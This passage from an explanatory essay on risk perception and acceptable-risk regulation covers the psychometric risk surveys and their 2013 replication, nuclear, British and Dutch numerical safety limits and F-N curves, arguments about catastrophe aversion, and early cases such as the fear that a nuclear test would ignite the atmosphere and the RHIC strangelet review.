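Nuclear power was an outlier on both factors. For *Rating the Risks*, the team also questioned students, experts, and members of the Active Club, a community service organisation. All the groups gave similar ratings on the nine scales, with nuclear power at or near the worst end of each. People rated X-rays, which also involve radiation, and non-nuclear electric power as more voluntary, more familiar, less dreaded and less catastrophic than nuclear power.

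The team also asked how many more people each activity would kill in a disastrous year than in an average one. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, and more than 25% expected at least 100,000 deaths. The American government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against it were about 2 million to 1 in a year with a hundred reactors running. *Rating the Risks* attributes much or all of the gap between nuclear power's high perceived risk and its low death toll to fear of such a disaster.

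The experts thought nuclear power much less risky than the laypeople did. They too had rated it as catastrophic and dreaded, but these ratings had no bearing on their risk scores. Those scores followed the number of deaths per year so closely that the experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean simply annual deaths. If so, experts and laypeople were partly answering different questions, and better information about death rates would not have made them agree.

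They also disagreed about a factual question, how bad an accident could be, and the laypeople's figures look too high. But the official figure left out people who would die of cancer years later, and experts' ranges of uncertainty can be much too narrow. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) quotes a review committee that was certain the Reactor Safety Study had understated its margins of error but couldn't say by how much. It also describes a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. If the ranges had been as reliable as intended and the engineers' errors independent, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

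### The 2013 replication

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, and dropped eight who were clearly not reading the instructions. The remaining 75 were 36 years old on average, and about half were Democrats. They earned $3 each for a questionnaire that took about 90 minutes.

Their rankings were close to those of the League members 35 years earlier, with correlations of 0.91 for benefits and 0.83 for risks. Electric power, vaccinations and antibiotics ranked highest for benefit, and handguns, nuclear power and smoking ranked highest for risk. Judgements of acceptable risk changed much more.

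| | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 75 |
| Answers that an activity was too risky | 50% | 26% |
| Answers that its risk was acceptable | 40% | 66% |
| Answers that it could be riskier | 10% | 8% |
| Correlation of acceptable risk with benefit, people who first judged risks | 0.42 | −0.19 |
| Same, people who first judged benefits | 0.31 | −0.12 |
| Differences accounted for by unfamiliarity | 59% | 47% |
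| Differences accounted for by dread | 21% | 37% |

Fox-Glassman and Weber thought people were more satisfied in 2013 partly because many of the activities had become safer. Far fewer Americans smoked, for example, and firearm deaths had fallen from 16 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 10.4 in 2011. They also suggested that the League members, whom the original team had described as liberal and environmentally minded, may have been harder to satisfy.

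The relationship between benefit and acceptable risk, which was the main 1978 result in Starr's favour, disappeared. The two negative correlations in the table are too small to distinguish from zero in a sample this small, and adding benefit to a statistical model that already contained dread and unfamiliarity did not improve its predictions of acceptable risk. The earlier correlation is therefore not a reliable way to work out how much extra risk a more useful technology may impose, though its disappearance doesn't show that people ignore benefits.

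Dread accounted for a larger share of the differences in ratings in 2013, though people did not dread the activities any more than before. The average rating on the gut-feeling scale was 2.85 in 1978 and 2.84 in 2013, but the ratings grouped differently. Lack of control and involuntariness, which had grouped with unfamiliarity in 1978, had large loadings on dread in 2013. So did catastrophic potential, with a loading of 0.85 on dread and only −0.18 on unfamiliarity. Commercial aviation helps explain the weak link to unfamiliarity, because it had the highest catastrophe rating, 6.00 out of 7, but by 2013 people thought of it as an old and well-understood risk.

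The replication used the 1978 list unchanged, so it included no newer technologies. People had had 35 years to get used to everything on the list, and they now rated the risks of all 30 activities as quite well known to science, so unfamiliarity was bound to explain less. Fox-Glassman and Weber offered another possible reason, that round-the-clock news had made dread more influential, but they said neither sample was large enough for a proper statistical comparison.

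Nuclear power moved from the extreme on unfamiliarity to tenth place out of 30. People still rated it the most involuntary, least controllable, most dreaded and most lethal item on the list, so decades of experience had apparently made it better understood but not much less frightening. Vaccinations rose on both factors, although they had become safer since 1978.

### Benefit and support for nuclear power

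Benefit plays a much bigger role in studies of nuclear power itself. In *Social Influence, Risk and Benefit Perceptions, and the Acceptability of Risky Energy*, de Groot, Schweiger and Schubert (2020) surveyed a representative sample of 948 people in the United Kingdom about nuclear power and shale gas. Perceived benefit mattered most for whether people found the technology acceptable. Perceived risk mattered more for shale gas, which people knew less about, than for nuclear power. Ho and colleagues had earlier combined 34 studies of nuclear power and also found that perceived benefit predicted acceptance better than perceived risk.

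This need not contradict the 2013 replication, because the comparisons are different. Fox-Glassman and Weber averaged everybody's answers for each technology to see whether the more useful technologies had higher acceptable risks. The energy surveys compared people judging the same technology, to see whether those who thought it more useful were more in favour of it. Somebody may support nuclear power because it is clean and reliable, and still insist that reactors should be far safer than cars.

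It is also unclear whether seeing a technology's benefits makes people approve of it. De Groot and colleagues describe the "affect heuristic", in which people start from an overall feeling about a technology and adjust their beliefs about its risks and benefits to match. On that account, supporters of nuclear power would rate its benefits highly partly because they already support it. Friends' opinions also mattered, mostly because they influenced what people believed about the risks and benefits.

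The larger difficulty in using these surveys to set a limit is that they measure only approval. A supporter may believe that a serious accident will happen once in a million years, and might become an opponent on learning that the figure was once in a thousand. The answers don't show where between those two figures support would end.

### Turning the answers into a limit

Fischhoff and his co-authors asked people for numbers, but each number was a multiple of a risk that the person had to imagine. "Eight times safer" gives a limit only if we know how dangerous the person thought the technology was at present, and people's ideas of death rates are often badly wrong. In Lichtenstein's studies of causes of death, which Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged that accidents killed as many Americans as diseases, when diseases actually killed about 15 times as many. Dividing the true risk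 by the requested factor would therefore give a limit that the person never had in mind.

The multiples look unreliable. In 2013, the people who had judged risks wanted police work to be 12.4 times safer and skiing 12.1 times safer, but they were content with the safety of handguns, which they had just rated the riskiest item on the list. Their acceptable risk for handguns was more than ten times that for motor vehicles, although the other group had rated motor vehicles more than twice as beneficial.

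The figure for skiing is a geometric mean, the 33rd root of the 33 answers multiplied together, which dampens the effect of extreme answers. If half of the 33 people were content with skiing as it was, and so counted as 1, the other half must have asked for it to be 12.1 × 12.1, or about 146, times safer on average. If only a quarter wanted more safety, as in the survey as a whole, they must have asked for it to be about 21,000 times safer on average. It is hard to believe that people meant either number literally.

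Even simple rankings depend on who answers. In *Rating the Risks*, the League members and students ranked nuclear power first for risk, while the Active Club ranked it eighth. *Images of disaster*, an article on public opposition to nuclear power, reports surveys mostly of people from the University of Oregon and the League in Eugene, not of the general public. Correlations calculated from group averages can also hide opposite ways of thinking. Slovic and colleagues cite an analysis of individuals by Tiemann and Tiemann, which found that some people saw useful activities as safe, while others saw certain activities as both very useful and very risky.

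The form of the question also affects the answers. *Facts vs. Fears* describes an experiment in which people saw a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and estimated how often each was to blame. When the researchers removed several reasons from the diagram, they expected the share assigned to "all other problems" to rise from about 8% to 47%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics did almost as badly. A survey that mentions a technology's cures but omits its accidents, or the reverse, will probably distort the answers in the same way.

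Describing a disaster may make it seem more likely. In the 1970s, geneticists who worked with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, drew public attention to a remote risk that new organisms might escape. The debate soon grew so heated that people seemed to imagine laboratories "full of raging beasts", as one observer put it. People on flood plains tend to make the opposite mistake. The geographer Robert Kates found that they treated the largest recent flood as the worst they needed to worry about, and had trouble imagining one that had never happened. People could overestimate or underestimate the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe, depending on whether they have recently heard a vivid description of it.

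None of the 30 activities could kill everybody, and the scale, which runs from killing people one at a time to killing "large numbers", has no separate rating for an event that would. Nuclear power scored about 6.4 out of 7 on this scale in 1978, so a technology that could end humanity could have scored at most 0.6 points higher. The method can show that people treat catastrophic risks differently, but it can't measure how much less risk they would accept as the death toll rises from a thousand to everyone.

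Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, saw the measurement of benefit as the weakest part of the research, a problem that better samples or wording would not fix. Economists usually measure a benefit by what people would pay for it, but it's unclear what someone's price for electricity would mean in a society that can't function without it. Cole and Withey suspected that benefit, like risk, has several dimensions, such as convenience, reliability and comfort, and that a single score would hide them.

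Cole and Withey also pointed out that nobody knew how much weight people give to perceived risk when they decide to oppose a technology. Like Fischhoff, they held that societies rarely decide about risk alone. They therefore thought it too early to name any threshold of socially acceptable risk, and expected campaigners and the public to challenge one that did not reflect how they decide. They recommended studying how people use their perceptions to make choices. The later failure to reproduce the link between benefit and acceptable risk makes their caution look justified.

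Slovic and colleagues did not think their research could settle every policy question, and saw it as more useful for predicting how people would react to a technology or an accident. They gave the example of the Three Mile Island accident, which killed nobody at the time and was expected to cause few if any cancer deaths, yet greatly damaged the nuclear industry. They suggested that an accident matters partly as a warning. People learn little about trains from a crash, however terrible, but a small failure in a technology they don't understand may make them think that worse is coming. Slovic and colleagues doubted that any formula based only on the number of deaths could have predicted the reaction to Three Mile Island.

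## Numerical limits for accidents that kill many, 1967 to today

Regulators needed formulas of this kind anyway, because an engineer designing a reactor has to know when it is safe enough. In the 1950s and 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission did without one. Its staff analyzed a few hypothetical severe accidents under pessimistic assumptions and checked that the plant's design and its distance from people would protect the public, but they did not calculate the remaining risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over in the 1970s. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), nobody had a method for calculating that risk until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

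### Farmer's curve

F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed a numerical limit for reactor accidents in 1967, at an international symposium on where to build reactors. He measured the size of an accident by its release of iodine-131, a radioactive fission product that escapes easily and collects in the thyroid gland. For each size of release he set the highest frequency he considered acceptable, and these limits formed a downward-sloping line on a graph. Designers had to make any accident above the line rarer or less severe. *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* (Griesmeyer and Okrent, 1981) reviews his proposal and several later ones.

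Like Starr, Farmer used logarithmic scales. His line had a slope of −1.5, so whenever the release grew tenfold, the permitted frequency fell by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32, and the permitted expected harm fell by a factor of about three. In later British papers, the line had a slope of −1, which permits the same expected harm at every release size. Farmer also suggested an overall limit of 0.01 premature deaths per reactor per year.

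A given release kills far more people near a city than on an empty coast, so the line did not limit deaths until somebody calculated them separately for each site. It also applied to one accident at a time. If a reactor had ten pipes that could each burst slightly less often than the line permitted, all ten would pass, although together they would burst almost ten times as often as the line permitted. Farmer expected only a few possible accidents at any reactor to come near the line. Lindell, in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, warned against confusing boundary lines like Farmer's with graphs of how probable accidents are. He described another useful presentation, common in safety assessments, which shows the probability that the harm will exceed any given size, as the F-N curve does.

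At the same symposium, Adams and Stone, of Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, preferred to limit individual risk. They noted that death rates in England, Wales, Scotland and Ireland differ by more than 1 in 100,000 a year, and inferred that an extra risk of that size would be too small to matter. It would shorten the average neighbour's life by about six days over a plant's 30 years. They saw no use in limiting total casualties, because the uncertainty about how much radioactivity would escape was far greater than any difference the choice of site could make.

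In 1978 and 1979, G. H. Kinchin, a colleague of Farmer's, drew lines limiting how often accidents could kill given numbers of people. He proposed that Britain's reactors should together be about as dangerous as meteorites, and gave each of an assumed 100 reactors a hundredth of that risk. The choice of meteorites was arbitrary but easy to understand. He reasoned that dying in ten years' time is better than dying today, so he permitted 30 times the frequency for deaths from cancer years after an accident.

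### The American safety goals

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission told the NRC to explain more clearly how safe it wanted reactors to be. The NRC's standing advisory panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, produced a trial set of limits in 1980. The committee used coal for comparison, estimating that pollution from a coal-fired plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly a year's output from a large station. It proposed a maximum of 10 delayed cancer deaths for nuclear power and a goal of fewer than two.

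The committee wanted large accidents to count for more than their death toll, so it gave early deaths a risk aversion coefficient of 1.2. An accident that caused N early deaths would count as N^1.2 deaths, which turns 100 into 251 and 1,000 into about 4,000. The NRC did not adopt this coefficient.

The NRC's 1986 safety goals start from the principle that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to anyone's life. For people living within a mile, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. For those within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. In the 1980s accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year and cancer about 2 in 1,000, so the limits come to roughly 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year. Many in the industry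 had asked for 1% instead.

These are limits on individual risk, even though the NRC described the cancer limit as a risk to "the population". Its advisers pointed this out in 1985. The figure does not depend on how many people live nearby, so a plant outside Chicago and one in the desert could both meet it, although an accident at the first would kill many more people. For society as a whole, the NRC said only that the risks should be comparable to or less than those of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. It left out sabotage because it had no basis for measuring that risk.

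The NRC tried to limit large accidents directly. Its 1986 statement proposed that a large release of radioactivity should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation, but did not define "large". The staff worked on a definition for several years and gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the 0.1% goals. The NRC instead used two simpler targets. The chance of serious damage to a reactor's core should be less than 1 in 10,000 a year, and if such damage happens, the containment building should fail no more than one time in ten. For a hundred reactors, these targets allow core damage about once a century and a containment failure about once in a thousand years.

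The goals do not bind any individual plant. NRC describes the 1986 document as a policy statement, not a regulation, that mainly influenced how the agency decides whether to make existing plants add safety equipment. According to NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors; Correction* (2026), the agency published another set of rules for commercial plants, built around risk assessment, in March 2026.

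### "As low as reasonably practicable"

If the risk from a British plant falls between HSE's limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year, the operator has to make it "as low as reasonably practicable". The courts defined this phrase in 1949, in a case about a coal miner who died when an unsupported tunnel collapsed. They held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and must act unless these are grossly out of proportion to the risk. Parliament put a similar duty into the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974.

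Suppose a safety valve would prevent 0.01 deaths a year for 30 years, or 0.3 deaths in all. If the regulator values preventing one death at £2 million, the valve is worth £600,000. At £700,000 the valve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but British law would still require it, because £700,000 is not grossly more than £600,000. Nobody has settled how much more counts as "grossly" more, and HSE leaves it to the circumstances of each case. The duty also applies to risks of death below 1 in a million a year, although HSE rarely asks for further measures at that level.

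American radiation rules have a similar principle, "as low as reasonably achievable". In 2026 the NRC proposed dropping it and relying on the existing dose limits, arguing that the principle can add cost and complexity without measurably improving safety. If the proposal takes effect, American plants will be able to stop reducing doses once they meet the limits, while British plants will still have to look for worthwhile improvements.

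### Drawing an F-N curve

HSE's 2001 restatement of the framework classed an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance was above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE took the figure from the installations at Canvey Island, whose risk the country had in the end tolerated, so the reasoning is much like Starr's. HSE gave only this one point, but analysts usually draw a line through it with a slope of −1.

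The Dutch government set a steeper limit in the 1980s for accidents that kill ten or more people outside a hazardous site. The permitted frequency is 1 in 1,000 a year divided by the square of the number of deaths. That is 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100, and 1 in a billion for 1,000.

Engineers at an imaginary chemical works beside a town have found four ways that escaping gas could kill people. The first three columns below give the deaths and yearly chance for each.

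| Accident | Deaths, N | Yearly chance | Yearly chance of N or more deaths, F | British-type line | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking joint | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 890 | 1 in 100 | none |
| Broken pipe | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 8,200 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Broken pipe, wind towards the town | 50 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 45,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Burst tank | 500 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 250 million |

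To calculate F, the engineers start with the worst accident and add the others one by one. Only the burst tank kills 500 people, so F for 500 deaths is 1 in 500,000. Three of the accidents kill at least 10, and their chances add up to 0.0001 + 0.00002 + 0.000002 = 0.000122, or 1 in 8,200.

They then plot N along the bottom of a graph and F up the side, with each grid line ten times the one before. The graph looks like a staircase going down to the right. It starts at 1 in 890 for one death, drops to 1 in 8,200 for 2 to 10 deaths, and keeps stepping down until it ends at 500 deaths. The works passes if the whole staircase lies below the limit line.

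This plant passes the British-type test, because each F is between a tenth and an eighth of the limit. It fails the Dutch test at every point, by a factor of 12 at 10 deaths, 55 at 50 deaths and 500 at 500 deaths.

### What the slope means

Multiplying deaths by yearly chance gives one expected death per thousand years for each of the four accidents. By the Dutch line, the burst tank is by far the worst of them, while by the British-type line all four are about equally bad.

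Both lines have the form F = k/N^a, where k sets the height of the line and −a is its slope. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so the expected number of deaths stays the same. Analysts call this risk-neutral. An installation exactly on the British-type line would cause an average of one death every 43 years from accidents that kill 10 to 100 people, and the same average from accidents that kill 100 to 1,000.

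With a slope of −2, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. The Dutch line allows accidents with 10 to 100 deaths to kill an average of one person every 5,600 years, and accidents with 100 to 1,000 deaths an average of one every 56,000 years. Allowing fewer average deaths from larger accidents is called catastrophe aversion, and any line steeper than −1 does this to some degree.

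Catastrophe aversion can also be built into a limit through how high the line is set. In 1977 a British construction research body proposed that the permitted chance of a structure collapsing should fall in proportion to the number of people in or near it. That rule alone is neutral, but the body also multiplied the permitted chance by a "social criterion factor" of 5 for masts and towers, 0.5 for bridges, 0.05 for houses and offices, and 0.005 for dams and places of assembly. With the same number of people at risk, the permitted chance of collapse would have been a thousand times lower for a dam than for a mast.

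The FAA limits the probability of each catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour, whether the airliner carries 50 people or 500. Each passenger has the same protection, but accidents that kill more people are allowed to happen just as often. Suppose an airliner with 200 people on board flies 3,000 hours a year and has a hundred possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit. Its chance of crashing from one of them is 1 in 3,300 a year, six times what the British-type line permits for 200 deaths. However, HSE's criterion concerns people who live near an installation, while airline passengers choose to fly.

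### The limits in force

| Limit | Standing at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aviation, one in a billion per flight-hour | In force. The American regulation requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", and the guidance supplies the number |
| American nuclear goals, 0.1% | In force as policy since 1986 |
| British individual risk, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year | In force as guidance on a legal duty |
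| British societal criterion, 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths | In force as guidance |
| Dutch individual risk, 1 in a million a year | In force, and binding for homes near hazardous sites |
| Dutch societal line | A guide value that authorities could exceed if they gave reasons. Since 2024 a new planning law has relied mainly on mapped danger zones around each site |

Koessler and colleagues note that the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now licenses British reactors, still uses the two figures for individual risk. It has a separate upper target of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 100 or more people. The British-type line would permit 1 in 10,000 for such accidents, so the nuclear target is ten times stricter than the limit for other installations. One reason may be that people particularly dread nuclear power.

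No regulator has a single limit for every technology. The limits in the table differ in what counts as one source of risk (a failure, a reactor or a whole site), and some don't specify a number of deaths.

### Extending the lines to 8 billion deaths

The people who drew these lines did not mean them for accidents that kill everyone. A factory accident kills at most thousands of people, and they based the lines on judgements about accidents of that size. Extending the lines that far is useful only for showing how much the slope matters.

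The British-type line, F = 0.01/N, gives a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year for an accident that kills 8 billion people. The Dutch line, F = 0.001/N², gives about 1 in 6.4 × 10^22 a year, which is 80 billion times stricter.

Almost all of that difference comes from the slope. At 50 deaths, the Dutch line is 500 times stricter than the British one. Extending both lines to 8 billion deaths widens the gap by another factor of 160 million, because their slopes differ. The table below keeps the British starting point, 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths, and changes only the slope.

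| Slope | Permitted yearly chance of killing 8 billion people |
|---|---|
| 0, as in aviation | 1 in 5,000 |
| −1, risk-neutral | 1 in 800 billion |
| −1.2, as in the American advisers' coefficient | 1 in 35 trillion |
| −1.5, as in Farmer's first line | 1 in 10^16 |
| −2, as in the Dutch line | 1 in 10^20 |

HSE's limit on individual risk would allow the same event a 1 in 10,000 chance a year. HSE's two limits therefore differ by a factor of 80 million when applied to this event, which neither was meant to cover.

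Even the neutral line would be extremely strict. Asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs strike the Earth about once in 100 million years, which is 8,000 times more often than the British-type line permits. Kinchin's meteorite benchmark would therefore give a much looser limit for an event on that scale.

It is also doubtful that anyone could show that a technology meets a limit of one in a trillion. In 1978 a Canadian working group proposed that applicants for a reactor licence should not be allowed to claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for the special safety systems, whatever their calculations showed. The group wanted to allow for uncertainty and to make designers work on both preventing accidents and limiting the damage. If each safeguard can be credited with reducing the risk by a factor of 1,000 at most, a hazard that arises once a year needs four safeguards that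 fail completely independently of one another to reach one in a trillion.

Bowen, who proposed a British limit on individual risk in 1975, thought it was a mistake to demand lower frequencies for potential disasters, because after a disaster nobody could easily tell whether the country had been unlucky or had trusted a bad risk analysis. He wanted regulators to keep the ordinary limit but insist on much stronger evidence, perhaps 99% confidence, that a plant met it. His suggestion seems sensible for chemical works. For a technology that could kill everyone, the ordinary limit would be far too loose, but he was right that lowering the limit does not make the risk analysis more reliable.

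### Is catastrophe aversion reasonable?

A regulator who followed the Dutch slope consistently would weight an accident by the square of its deaths. One accident killing 100 people would then be as bad as 10,000 separate deaths, and preventing it would justify letting thousands of people die one at a time, which few people would accept. Authorities can meet a limit on one site without taking money from road safety, so the limit is not quite a rate of exchange between lives. But money is finite, and spending it on very rare disasters leaves less to protect people from other risks.

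Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, quotes Lichtenstein and colleagues, who thought officials had a moral obligation to save as many lives as possible. This implies treating a death in a disaster like any other death. The economists Zeckhauser and Viscusi agreed and considered the way society managed risk deeply flawed. Heart disease, smoking and obesity kill at least a hundred times more Americans than hurricanes, airline crashes and nuclear accidents, yet officials worry a great deal about the disasters.

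Linnerooth-Buyer examined what people might dislike about disasters by comparing three risks that the same 1,000 people might face. In Risk A, each person has a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. In Risk B, there is a 1 in 10 chance that all of them face a 1 in 100 chance of dying, and otherwise they are safe. In Risk C, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all of them die together. In all three cases, each person's chance of death is 1 in 1,000 and the expected number of deaths is one.

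If the 1,000 people care only about their own chance of surviving, each would pay the same to remove any of the three risks. An economist who adds up these payments must then rate the risks as equally bad. Linnerooth-Buyer argued that people may also care about other things, and separated two reasons for preferring A. One is an aversion to large numbers of deaths from a common cause. Economists can fit this into a theory of rational choice, but it seems to imply that lives are worth more when they are lost in large groups. The other is an aversion to having a single chance event decide everyone's fate, when each person wants some control over their own. She found this second aversion easier to defend morally, although analysts often dismiss it as irrational.

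The chance that nobody dies in a given year is 37% under Risk A, 90% under Risk B and 99.9% under Risk C. Someone who wants above all a year without deaths should choose C, the most catastrophic of the three. So concern for human life does not by itself determine whether to prefer or avoid the more catastrophic risk.

In 1984 Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff used their idea of accidents as warnings to argue in *Management Science* that no function of the number of deaths, whatever its exponent, was a good enough guide for society's decisions. They recommended that analysts estimate the fear, new rules and closed plants that may follow an accident, instead of raising the death toll to a power. This is a good argument against the American coefficient of 1.2 and the Dutch square, which apply the same penalty to every technology. But a regulator who adopted their approach would have to predict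 the public's reaction to every accident, which is probably harder than predicting the accident.

A better reason for catastrophe aversion is that a society may not recover from a very large loss. Griesmeyer and Okrent contrasted such a catastrophe with fairly constant yearly losses, which a society can plan for even when they are big. A town may survive the loss of 100 people but collapse after losing half its population. If recovery is what matters, the limit should be close to neutral for accidents that a country can absorb and become much stricter where recovery is in doubt. No straight line does this, whatever its slope. The Dutch line adds a heavy penalty as deaths rise from 10 to 100, although a country would almost certainly recover from either loss, and the neutral line treats killing all 8 billion people as only twice as bad as killing half of them.

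### Options instead of risks

The NRC commissioned the 1980 guide by Fischhoff and colleagues while preparing its goals. The guide's objection to any single number applies to all the limits above.

Suppose a town can get its electricity from a plant that gives each resident a 1 in 50,000 yearly chance of death, or pay twice as much for one with a 1 in 100,000 chance. Most residents may choose the cheaper plant. If someone then invents a plant that costs no more than the cheaper one and is ten times safer, nearly everybody will want that instead. The 1 in 50,000 risk has become unacceptable, although the residents value their lives and money as before. A fixed limit of 1 in 20,000 would have permitted the old plant both before and after the invention, and a limit of 1 in 80,000 would have forbidden it even when residents preferred it.

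Fischhoff later found support for this in the work of the US Environmental Protection Agency. After a court case about vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, the agency had to decide what level of risk from such pollutants was acceptable. It surveyed the limits that government and independent bodies used, and concluded that no fixed level would suit every programme. The right level depended on how certain and reversible the harm was, whether people had chosen the risk, whether they received compensation, and what the alternatives were. Fischhoff thought that finding the same limit everywhere would have been a serious criticism of the regulators.

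The objection matters in practice because, as Griesmeyer and Okrent noted, the cost of safety measures may force a country to choose a more harmful alternative. The NRC's advisers attributed 10 to 200 deaths to a year's electricity from each coal plant. If a strict nuclear limit made reactors too expensive and coal replaced them, the limit might therefore increase deaths.

Regulators can reply that choosing between technologies is usually not their job. In the United States, politicians and investors decide whether to build a plant, and Griesmeyer and Okrent doubted that the NRC had the authority to choose between nuclear power and coal. Once someone decides to build a reactor, the engineers need to know how safe to make it. Without a number, according to the industry's Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, regulators tend to try in vain to eliminate almost all risk from whatever hazard they are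 examining.

They can also point out that the better limits do take account of benefits and alternatives. The NRC compares reactors with competing sources of electricity. HSE fixes only the two ends of its scale, and between them it considers the cost of further precautions. The regulators also don't decide by the numbers alone. The NRC's 1982 proposal described its figures as an aid to professional judgement, and the agency treats a risk calculation as one factor among several. Fischhoff did not reject numerical tests entirely. He thought an analysis of who gains and who loses could put the burden of proof on one side of an argument, as long as nobody used it to replace the political process.

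This is a good defence of limits for reactors and chemical works, where people know roughly what they gain and what else they could build. It is weaker for a technology whose benefits nobody has measured and which has no obvious substitute. In 1977 Okrent and Whipple proposed limits that depended on how much society needs an activity. The most exposed person could face an extra 2 in 10,000 chance of death per year from an essential activity, 2 in 100,000 from a beneficial one, and 2 in a million from a peripheral one. They wanted analysts to show with about 90% confidence that an activity met its limit, so a more uncertain risk would need a lower best estimate. But if a technology had a very small chance of doing enormous harm, they thought society should decide case by case, and consider above all how essential the technology was.

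## Experiments that might end the world or start a pandemic, 1942 to 2026

Okrent and Whipple wanted society to decide about technologies with a tiny chance of enormous harm, but scientists have sometimes made such decisions themselves. The earliest case was the atomic bomb. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that by 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, later director of the Los Alamos laboratory, had considered the "terrible possibility" that a nuclear explosion would set the atmosphere on fire. The bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released would heat the surrounding air, and the reaction might then spread around the planet.

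### Igniting the atmosphere

The best-known calculation is in a Los Alamos report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy that very hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose. Fusion can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Hot air loses energy mainly because its electrons emit radiation that passes through the surrounding air.

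Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed that nearly every collision close enough for two nuclei to touch would cause a reaction. They also assumed that all the energy released would stay where it was produced. Even with these assumptions, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of only about 1.6. But a bomb would have to heat more than 1,000 cubic metres of air to that temperature, far more than any bomb then planned could heat, and in so large a volume the electrons would also lose energy in another way.

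In the 1946 Los Alamos report "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a nuclear reaction to spread through the nitrogen in the air. They considered further work highly desirable because their argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis. They gave no probability.

The number usually quoted comes from Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him for *American Weekly* in 1959. According to Nautilus, she reported that Compton had decided the project should proceed only if the calculated chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and that the scientists' estimate met that limit. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million,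 which is nine times smaller. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone works out to about 6,900 expected deaths, and a one-in-three-million chance to about 770.

It is doubtful that anyone used either figure as a criterion in 1945. Kent, a Cambridge physicist, pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that no such probability can be derived from the 1946 analysis. He also asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, about the number. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run the chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Someone who meant this literally would not have accepted even three chances in a million.

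Kent nevertheless thought Compton had probably said it, because he never corrected a story that made him seem willing to gamble with everyone's lives. If so, Compton, one of the men in charge, believed in 1959 that a risk of about this size had been only just worth taking to get the bomb during the war. Buck's readers don't seem to have minded, since no controversy followed. The "Compton constant", a recent measure of the danger from advanced AI, is named after him.

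Percy Bridgman, a Nobel prizewinning physicist outside the project, objected in March 1946, before the navy exploded a bomb under water. He wrote to Bethe that water might ignite too. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. But he thought any argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe would look very weak to an outsider, and he feared that the public would turn against science if it learned how thin the argument was.

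### The Moon as a safety test

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it would make a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing many particles called strange quarks. If strangelets existed, were stable and had a negative charge, one might absorb ordinary nuclei and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth.

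The laboratory commissioned a safety review from four physicists. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered each of the conditions for this disaster unlikely and thought that physical theory alone ruled it out. They also cited evidence from the Moon, which heavy nuclei in cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting for about 5 billion years. If such collisions easily made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would have turned into strange matter long ago.

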